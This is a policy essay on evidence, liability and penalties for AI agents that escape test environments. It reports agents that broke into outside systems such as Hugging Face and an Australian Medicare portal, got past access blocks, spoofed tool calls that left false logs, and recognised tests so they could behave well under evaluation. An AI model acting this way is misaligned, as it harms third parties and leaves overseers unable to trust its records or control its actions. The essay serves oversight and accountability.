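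*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic that year found that some models misbehaved more often when researchers made them less aware of being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had come to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A regulator can't simply correct for this, because the size of the effect varies with the model and the test.

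A flat ban on unauthorised connections avoids most of these difficulties, because a single connection is a breach. Proving the breach still requires finding that connection, but it doesn't require predicting how the agent would behave elsewhere.

### Logs and the right to see them

Network logs are the most direct evidence. A complete record of outgoing connections would show when an agent connected to an outside server and how much data it sent. The server's owner could say whether they had given permission, and the server's own logs should match.

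Records of the agents' own actions are less reliable. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the OpenAI agents that escaped in July, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. A tool call is an agent's request to use other software, and a spoofed one can leave a false record of what the agent did. The reviewers described the spoofing as small-scale, but even a few false entries would let a lawyer cast doubt on the rest. A log from a separate gateway between the test network and the internet would be more reliable, because the agents could not alter the gateway.

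Someone also has to read the log. OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for roughly a week, according to a lawmakers' letter quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. In late October, the company said it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If so, the warning signs were detectable. But engineers who know how an attack went can adjust a monitor to catch it, so the replay doesn't show how many new attacks the monitors would miss or how many false alarms they would raise.

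Outsiders need a legal right to the logs as well. OpenAI had still not released the relevant ones on 10 August, according to a letter published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026). House Democrats sent the company 23 questions, due by 24 August, but they were in the minority and could not make its executives testify (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). They asked how OpenAI monitors agents during tests and whether the agents had evaded its controls (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

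The European Commission already has the power to demand documents and test models. Documents are more useful for investigating a past escape, because testing a model months later would show its capabilities but not what it did in July.

An auditor could check whether the gateway records every connection and whether staff follow up alarms. But at the assurance levels feasible today, the auditor could not rule out that a dishonest developer had deleted a log. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate in September that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models, and asked for mandatory independent audits. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that also campaigns for such audits, said that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). That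 difficulty is a reason to audit the gateway and the people who watch it, because a connection is much easier to interpret than a model's reasoning.

### What employees can reveal

Months before the July escape, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests, according to a letter that 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI on 29 October. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The letter, which Constantin reports on, cites The New York Times for this account. The lawmakers also wrote that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter.

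Such a warning would be strong evidence of carelessness, because it would show that managers knew about the weakness and did nothing. Logs can rarely show what managers knew. The warning wouldn't prove that an agent had escaped, though, which is all that must be proved under a flat prohibition. A court would want to see the original messages, since the public account is third-hand.

The same letter concerns three safety researchers OpenAI had fired. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with a researcher at Redwood Research. According to the company, they lost their jobs because they had mishandled sensitive information, and their safety warnings played no part. All three deny passing anything confidential to outsiders. Without the messages, it is hard to tell who is right.

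California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the authorities or to people inside the company who have the power to act, but doesn't clearly cover a conversation with an outside research group. A regulator that wants evidence from employees therefore needs its own confidential channel, with staff who can understand a technical complaint and ask the company to preserve the records.

### Deadlines for reporting an escape

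A developer usually has the best evidence of an escape, which is why many laws and proposals require developers to report serious incidents. The table compares how these laws and proposals would treat an AI agent that breaks into another company's server during testing without injuring anyone.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would it cover the escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the AI Act applies to the test |
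| California's SB 53 | Mainly injury from loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model's dangerous deception of its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only if the agent also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Much the same as California |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | Incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to others | 15 days | No |
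| House Democrats' request | Misalignment and safety incidents | 48 hours | Probably, but companies may refuse |

The EU deadline comes from the voluntary Code, while the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". California's trigger for deception excludes evaluations designed to produce deception, so a developer could argue that it does not cover a hacking test.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not have required OpenAI to report the July breach, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, which put it outside the bill's reporting requirement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Congress could close this gap by excluding only what happens inside the test environment. A developer would then have to report an agent that attacked somebody else's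 server, but not one that attacked a practice server.

The request by House Democrats has the shortest of the five deadlines, 48 hours, which the National Law Review describes as running from detection. Leading Democrats on committees responsible for AI wrote to five frontier companies on 29 October, according to Targeted News Service, but the request has no legal force.

A short reporting deadline helps little if the company is slow to notice an incident. If it takes a week to notice, as OpenAI did, a 48-hour rule produces a report on day 9 and a 15-day rule on day 22. If it takes 90 days, the reports arrive on days 92 and 105, when the difference hardly matters. Anthropic failed to detect three break-ins by its models for months, according to another letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office. Because these deadlines generally depend on what the developer knows, a careless developer can stay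 within the law for longer than one that watches its agents closely. A containment law should also require developers to monitor the gateway and review alarms within, say, 24 hours.

Companies have legal reasons to be careful about what they write down, too. The National Law Review advises them to catalogue their AI incidents, but also to review their rules on keeping documents and on legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A law can reduce this problem by specifying which logs a company must keep, for how long, and in what form.

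### How countries could check one another

A treaty needs checks that work even when governments distrust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a country would have to defeat several to cheat.

| Layer | What it could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | What work the chips have done | The country that holds the chips may tamper with them |
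| Network taps | Data moving between groups of chips, to compare with the declared work | Both sides must trust the device |
| Analogue sensors | Physical signs of computation, such as power use | A country may disguise the signs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden projects and false declarations | Staff may fear punishment |
| Interviews with staff | Conflicts between people's accounts and the records | Governments may coach the staff |
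| Intelligence gathering | Undeclared sites and plans to cheat | Showing the evidence may expose its source |

The chip features, taps and sensors are not ready for this use. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested, and a government would have far more resources to attack them than an ordinary hacker would. The other three layers don't need new hardware and could start sooner, but they work badly in a country where an engineer can be imprisoned for talking to a foreign inspector.

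The proposal covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. It suits a limit on large training runs better than it suits the containment rule, because a few agents under test can run on far fewer chips. Taps could help at large test sites if they recorded internet connections as well as traffic between chips.

The containment rule has an advantage over a limit on training, however, because an escape leaves traces on a computer that the developer does not own. If an American developer's agent broke into a Barbadian bank, Barbados could examine the bank's logs without anyone's permission, though it might need the developer's records to confirm whose agent broke in. A treaty could require each country to preserve and share those records once another country had shown evidence of a break-in. Sharing records would be a much smaller concession than letting foreign inspectors into a data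 centre, so governments might agree to it earlier.

### Three products that passed

A product can pass a test by recognising it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their software used signs such as steering wheel position to detect an emissions test, and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable equipment, which led to an official investigation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, and the scandal cost it more than €30 billion in fines, repairs, buybacks and settlements.

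Volkswagen was able to cheat on emissions tests, despite a clear limit and working laboratory equipment, because its cars' software could easily recognise the tests. AI regulators should therefore run some of their tests under conditions that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use, at times the developer doesn't choose. They may still find it harder to prove wrongdoing than the car regulators did, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software, and investigators could find the code and the people responsible.

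The certifier of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, did not examine the product closely enough. PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and gave notice before visiting the factory. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after about 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison. Because the company had gone bankrupt, patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

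In *Schmitt* (2017), a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The German courts rejected the patient's claim, but French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The company said that PIP had deceived it too.

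The better lesson from PIP is that the law should require auditors to investigate before anyone has reason to be suspicious. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of many medical devices at least once every five years. AI auditors would need to visit much more often. They should copy the gateway logs themselves and compare them with bills for computing power. A similar check of PIP's purchase records might have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone.

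The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX had a different weakness, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing's own employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made this software more powerful during development, but its technical pilots didn't tell the FAA officials who decided on pilot training. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. This included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of about $244 million.

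Regulators can't do every check themselves, since developers have more engineers and know their own designs better. But regulators should not delegate decisions about new and dangerous features, and should require a new review when such a feature changes. For example, if a developer gives an agent under test a new tool for finding flaws in networks, the agent's earlier containment check should no longer count.

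### Who should have to prove what

Usually, whoever accuses a company of breaking the law has to prove it. Some people would instead require AI developers to prove that they complied, because the developers have the logs, the models and most of the people who understand them. If the accuser must prove everything, a developer benefits from keeping poor records.

The test results at the start show how much it matters who bears the burden of proof. A developer whose agents escape once in 20,000 runs has half the escape rate the limit allows. If it had to prove its compliance with 30,000 runs, it would succeed only if no agent escaped. That would happen about 22% of the time, so it would usually be found in breach despite complying. A developer whose agents escape twice in 10,000 runs has double the allowed rate, but a regulator that had to prove the breach with 30,000 runs would fail about 61%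 of the time.

With 300,000 runs, the safe developer could prove its compliance about 92% of the time, and the regulator would almost always catch the unsafe developer. Where more testing is cheap, regulators should require it before arguing about the burden of proof, though testing cannot replace a missing log of a past escape.

British workplace safety law offers a precedent for shifting part of the burden of proof to the defendant. Prosecutors must show that an employer exposed people to a risk, and the employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. English courts have accepted this even in criminal cases, partly because the employer chose to run the business and knows what precautions it took. The EU's product liability rules let courts presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

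The due process objection is still serious. A company may lose a log because a disk failed, and an official who dislikes the company could treat the missing log as proof of guilt. The government's order against Anthropic in June shows why developers would worry about having to prove their innocence to officials who don't explain the accusation.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle for the containment rule than for most other rules. A gateway log mainly contains addresses, times and amounts of data, and the regulator rarely needs to see the model itself. For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read it on site under strict confidentiality, or giving them an AI summary. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and possible buyers. But an AI summary would be weak evidence in court unless an independent expert could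 check it against the original.

A fair compromise would make the regulator prove that an agent under test had reached an outside system, and make the developer prove that the system's owner had agreed, since the developer can easily produce a written permission if it has one. In a case about fines or compensation, a court could presume that missing logs required by law would have supported the accusation, unless the developer had a good explanation. When someone might go to prison, the state should have to prove the whole case.

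Regulators could test whether this shift is needed by planting breaches. With the developers' consent, independent testers could set up servers outside the test environments and arrange 100 unauthorised and 100 permitted connections to them. Separate teams would then investigate all 200. Some teams would have only the powers that regulators have now, while others would also have logs that developers are required to keep and a presumption against developers that lack them. If the teams with current powers proved 95 of the breaches, there would be little reason to move the burden of proof. If they proved only 40, and the stronger powers raised that to 90 while leading teams to mistake no more than one or two permitted connections for breaches, the case for moving it would be strong. The test would also show how many of the breaches the developers noticed and reported themselves.

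## Who is responsible when an AI agent breaks a rule?

Logs can prove that an AI agent broke into someone else's server, but a court still has to decide who is legally responsible. OpenAI said the July attack on Hugging Face was evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That may well be accurate, but it also helps OpenAI's legal position, because many laws punish people only for what they meant to do.

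### The incidents and the lawsuits

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when about 700 agents escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they were active for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for material to help them with the test. The agents opened five customer datasets that seemed related to such tests, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

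According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

In August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law" (City & State PA, 2026). Members of a US Senate subcommittee sent the company questions in September, according to *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* (Clough, 2026). California served a subpoena at the end of that month, announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026). The state sued on 16 November.

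California's complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although the company had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Not all of the losses of control were successful attacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. OpenAI told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has found (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

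A second OpenAI incident happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, using a mailbox for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

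TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days between the breach and the email, and dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. OpenAI was therefore unaware of the breach for about 54 days, then knew for about 30 days without telling the victim. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and the incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

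The damage seems to have been small. California's complaint mentions "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", but Albanese called the portal "non-sensitive", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

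Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Malware from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic didn't notice the break-ins for months, so it can't have warned the victims promptly. The European Commission has sent information requests to Anthropic and OpenAI. NPR reported that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

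Private groups have also gone to court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026). In November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They are seeking court orders rather than money (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT, on grounds including negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). After the incidents, Florida's attorney general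 asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

A state or an advocacy group brought each of these suits, rather than an organisation whose computers the agents entered. This could be a serious problem for the advocacy groups, because California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general sue on the public's behalf but requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the conduct. A judge could dismiss the groups' cases on that ground without deciding who is responsible for an agent's actions.

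### Why intent is hard to find

The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". California's computer-access law, on which LASST relies, generally applies only to a person who acts "knowingly". Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits the offence only if they intend to cause the access and know it is unauthorised.

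In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff apparently intended the agent only to research medical spending. The agent got past the blocks, but it is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. If an engineer had told the agent to break in, the engineer would be guilty, because someone who deliberately uses a tool, an animal or a small child to commit a crime is guilty of it. Without such an instruction, the agent committed the act but no legal person intended it.

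The same gap appears outside hacking. The Public Citizen suit cites a report that an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A person who gives police a false tip usually commits an offence only if they know it is false.

Under an unusual rule in Australian law, a court can attribute intent or knowledge to a company whose "corporate culture" encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. This sounds similar to California's allegation that OpenAI's culture put rapid development ahead of safety. But an employee, officer or agent of the company must still have committed the physical act, and "agent" means somebody with legal authority to act for the company. Australian judges would have to interpret the word more broadly to cover software.

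A company that keeps running agents after seeing them escape can also hardly call the next escape unforeseeable. According to California's complaint, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours. But foreseeing that an agent might break in is closer to recklessness than to intent, and recklessness does not satisfy a statute that requires intentional access.

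California's attorney general chose claims that mostly avoid the problem of proving intent. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading and unfair business practices, and a public nuisance claim depends on whether the company's conduct unreasonably interfered with the public's rights. Negligence doesn't require intent either. The problem is therefore mainly in criminal law and in civil laws that copy its wording. It still matters because those are the laws written specifically to protect computers.

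### Judging the act instead of the mind

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should hold AI agents to objective standards of conduct. A court could presume that an agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, as courts sometimes do with people, or ask whether the agent behaved as a reasonable person would have. Either way, the people and companies behind the agent would bear the consequences. Ayres and Balkin worry that otherwise a company could escape liability by giving a job to software instead of an employee.

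This standard works well for the Medicare breach. When a website denies access to a file, a careful researcher stops or asks for permission. The agent did neither, so it failed the standard, and the court would not need a theory of how the model works internally to decide that.

The reasonable-person standard works less well when an agent does something with no human equivalent, such as sending 10,000 requests a second or coordinating with 700 copies of itself. A court might have to compare the agent with other agents, which would let an industry with poor practices set a low standard for itself.

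The law could hold a company responsible for its AI agent's conduct as it holds an employer responsible for an employee's. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even ones it forbade. Anat Lior made this comparison in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) and argued that the humans behind an AI system should be strictly liable for what it does. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act relies on a similar idea.

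Employers can be liable for acts they never hired anyone to do, which weakens the usual objection that nobody hired the agent to hack. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a sailor returned drunk to a Coast Guard ship in a Brooklyn dry dock, turned some wheels and flooded the dock. Nobody had ordered this and it did not benefit the Coast Guard, but an American appeal court held the government liable because damage by sailors going to and from their ship was a characteristic risk of its activity. Liability is much easier to justify for the agents of 2026, since both the Medicare agent and, apparently, the Hugging Face agents were trying to do their tasks.

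It is harder to say whose employee the agent is once another company uses it. English judges faced a similar question in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947). A harbour board had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who told the driver what to lift, and he injured a man. The board had to pay because it still controlled how he worked the crane. By that reasoning, the developer would often remain responsible for an agent it rents out, because the customer sets the task but the developer's training largely determines how the agent does it.

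### Duties or rights for the agent itself

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. Agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. The paper's main concern is obedient "henchmen", agents that carry out illegal orders a human employee would refuse. It also notes that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so programmers no longer need to translate each law into code.

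A legal duty placed on an AI agent has no force by itself, because the agent has no property or liberty to lose through a fine or prison sentence. The duty would be useful for regulating the people who use agents. A government could forbid its departments to use agents that haven't been shown to follow the law, and a court could hold an operator liable for its agent's breach of duty.

Laws are often vague or conflict between countries, so an agent told to follow the law might refuse lawful work or follow the wrong country's rule. An agent that recognises tests might also obey the law only while it believes someone is watching. Neither difficulty excuses the Medicare breach, where the portal repeatedly blocked access. But a law that covered only agents in ordinary use would not have covered either OpenAI incident, because the company was testing agents with reduced safeguards. Hacking tests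 need a model that is willing to hack, but a law-following agent could still take part if it were required to limit its attacks to systems whose owners had agreed.

Some scholars would give AI systems legal personality, as the law does with companies. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected the following year, and in 2020 Parliament said it saw no need for the idea. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein revived part of it in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that AI systems with the right to own property and make contracts would have something to lose, and therefore more reason to cooperate with people.

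If an AI agent were a legal person with its own money, it could pay its victims, but only as much as someone had given it. If a developer gives an agent $1 million and the agent causes $20 million of damage, the victim loses $19 million unless they can also sue the developer. If they can't, the developer's losses are limited, like those of a shareholder in an ordinary company. It is also unclear who the "person" would be when 700 copies of a model act together and their operator can delete them all afterwards.

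When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and made the airline pay. Legal personality for AI systems may become worth discussing if they turn out to have interests of their own, but it adds little to company liability as a way to compensate victims such as a hacked hospital.

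### A break-in with five possible defendants

OpenAI both trained and deployed the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, so there was one obvious company to blame. Most commercial uses involve more parties.

Suppose a developer rents out an agent. An outside testing firm has reported that the agent respects access limits. An accountancy firm, the deployer, runs the agent on a cloud company's servers and gives it unrestricted internet access. One of the firm's clients, the user, asks the agent to compare hospital prices. A hospital's website blocks access to some files, so the agent breaks in and corrupts the billing records, costing the hospital $20 million.

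| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the agent reacts to a refusal | A great deal, after the incidents of 2026 | High |
| Testing firm | The quality of its test and report | That customers might rely on a wrong report | Usually low |
| Cloud host | The servers, which it can switch off | Very little until somebody complains | High |
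| Deployer | The agent's permissions and monitoring | Some risk, mostly from what the developer tells it | Varies |
| User | The request | Almost nothing | Usually low |

A user who asks an AI agent an ordinary question should not be liable if the agent breaks into a system to get files. The user should be liable if they told the agent to get the files by any means, because they would then have asked for the break-in.

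The cloud host should be responsible only once the hospital reports the attack, even though its wealth makes it an attractive defendant. Before the report, it had no reason to watch what the accountancy firm was doing, and most customers would not want it to. If it then leaves the agent running for another day, it should pay for that day's damage.

The testing firm's responsibility depends on why it missed the flaw. If the agent recognised the test and behaved well, a careful tester might have missed it too. But if the firm never tested what happens when a request is refused, it was careless. In the breast implant case, French courts held a certifier liable to people it had no contract with, and the same could happen to an AI tester. If the test had caused the break-in, the tester's share of the responsibility would be much larger, because whoever sets up the network controls whether an agent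 can get out.

The deployer chose to give the agent open access to the internet when a list of approved websites might have been enough. But the developer should probably bear the largest share of the responsibility, because it could have trained the agent to stop when a website refused it access, which would have protected every deployer's customers.

### Who pays when one party can't

Suppose a court puts 60% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the deployer and 10% on the testing firm, and the deployer can pay only $1 million.

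| Rule | Hospital receives | Developer finally pays | Deployer pays | Testing firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone is liable | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Joint liability | $20 million | $17 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Shares by fault | $15 million | $12 million | $1 million | $2 million |

Sole liability is simplest for the hospital, which needs to identify only one defendant. Nuclear law puts liability on the operator for the same reason. But the accountancy firm would have no legal reason to restrict the agent's access, even if doing so cost very little. The developer could respond by writing restrictions into its contracts and cutting off customers who ignore them. That could work for an agent on the developer's own servers, where the developer can see what customers do.

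Dividing liability by fault is fairer to each defendant, but it leaves the hospital $5 million short even though the hospital did nothing wrong. The hospital would also have to prove each company's share of the fault, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

Under joint liability, the hospital can collect the whole $20 million from any one of the three, and whoever pays can then claim the others' shares from them. The EU's Product Liability Directive makes companies jointly liable when the law holds more than one responsible for the same damage. This can leave a minor defendant paying the full amount. If the developer also went bankrupt, the testing firm could owe $20 million despite being only 10% at fault. Few firms would agree to audit frontier models on those terms, and many US states have limited joint liability because of similar complaints.

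A mixed rule seems best. The developer would owe the victim the full amount and could recover the other parties' shares from them, while everyone else would owe only their own share. The hospital would get its $20 million, and the testing firm would owe at most $2 million. The developer would bear the $5 million that the deployer couldn't pay, which would give it a reason to rent agents only to businesses with insurance. The developer should have a defence if a deployer switched off safeguards against clear instructions, because otherwise it would be paying for the deployer's decision.

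### Open-weight models

That rule depends on the developer being able to supervise its customers, which it can't do when strangers run an open-weight model on their own computers. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes removing the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. If a stranger does this to an openly published agent and uses it to attack the hospital, ordinary criminal law applies because the stranger intended the crime. But the police may never find the stranger, who probably couldn't pay $20 million anyway.

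The case for holding the developer liable is that its decision to publish the model was the last point at which anyone could control it. The developer knew that some people would remove the safeguards and that it could never recall the model. If developers weren't liable after publication, a company could also avoid liability for a dangerous model by giving it away instead of renting it out.

On the other side, courts are often reluctant to make one person pay for another's independent crime. A steel maker, for example, doesn't compensate stabbing victims. Open models also let universities, small companies and poorer countries study and use AI without depending on a few American and Chinese suppliers. A university that faced unlimited liability for every later version would stop publishing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024)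 that the relevant danger is what an open model adds to what criminals could already do with other tools.

The steel comparison is weak for a model that can break into a hospital by itself, because steel does nothing without a person. The marginal-risk argument is better. If ten equally capable models were already available, one more release probably made little difference to the hospital.

Lawmakers have tried to use computing power to decide when responsibility for a modified model passes from its original developer to whoever modified it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible unless the later training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For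 a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this, so a company can make the most dangerous kind of change without taking on a provider's duties.

It would be better to judge the developer by what it did before publishing the model. The developer should have to try removing the safeguards itself, measure what the model can then do, and compare the result with models already available. If the stripped model could break into hospital computer systems much better than the others, publishing it was careless, and the developer should share liability for attacks that depend on that ability. If the developer tested honestly and found little added danger, only the stranger should pay. Some victims would then get nothing, so a compensation fund may be needed.

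### What a ruling could settle

A judgment in California's case could decide whether a company commits an unfair practice or creates a public nuisance when its agents break into computers that nobody told them to enter. The evidence may matter just as much. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes. Missing them may have been careless, but ignoring them would mean the company knew about the danger and went ahead. Internal messages and the records of the 80 or so incidents should show which happened.

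If the parties settle, as Character.AI and Google did in the chatbot cases, OpenAI might have to change its testing, but the settlement would give other courts no guidance on the law. If LASST is allowed to sue, its case would test whether "knowingly" covers a company that runs agents it has already seen escape.

The Australian investigation can establish what the portal blocked and what the agent did next, which would show how closely the agent's conduct resembles deliberate trespass. It can also show how much an outdated government system contributed, which a court would consider if Australia claimed compensation. But neither case involves a separate deployer or user, so how courts would divide compensation among several companies will remain uncertain until a victim sues every company in a supply chain and a judge sees all their logs.

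## Which penalties would change a developer's behaviour?

A court can hold a developer responsible for an escape and still leave it richer than if it had obeyed the law. That depends on what the developer gained, how likely regulators were to catch it, and how large a penalty they can impose. The EU bases its largest fines on turnover, a company's total sales in a year, while the American states and South Korea use fixed sums.

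| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Fines by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None announced |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the same | National authorities | None, as the main duties start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | National authorities | None known |
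| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | None known |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general | None, as it starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general | None, as it starts in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT | None known, during a grace period of at least a year |

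The California Business and Professions Code (2026) ties the penalty to the severity of the violation. The bill's maximum was once $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis, but legislators cut it to $1 million. Illinois raises its maximum only for repeat violations, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Congress may not go much higher, since the bipartisan federal bill discussed in June would also have charged $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

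These amounts are tiny for a frontier developer. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That averages $1 million every 72 minutes.

### When a fine is large enough

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version, a company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. If the gain is G and the chance of being caught and fined is p, the fine F has to be larger than G/p to deter the company.

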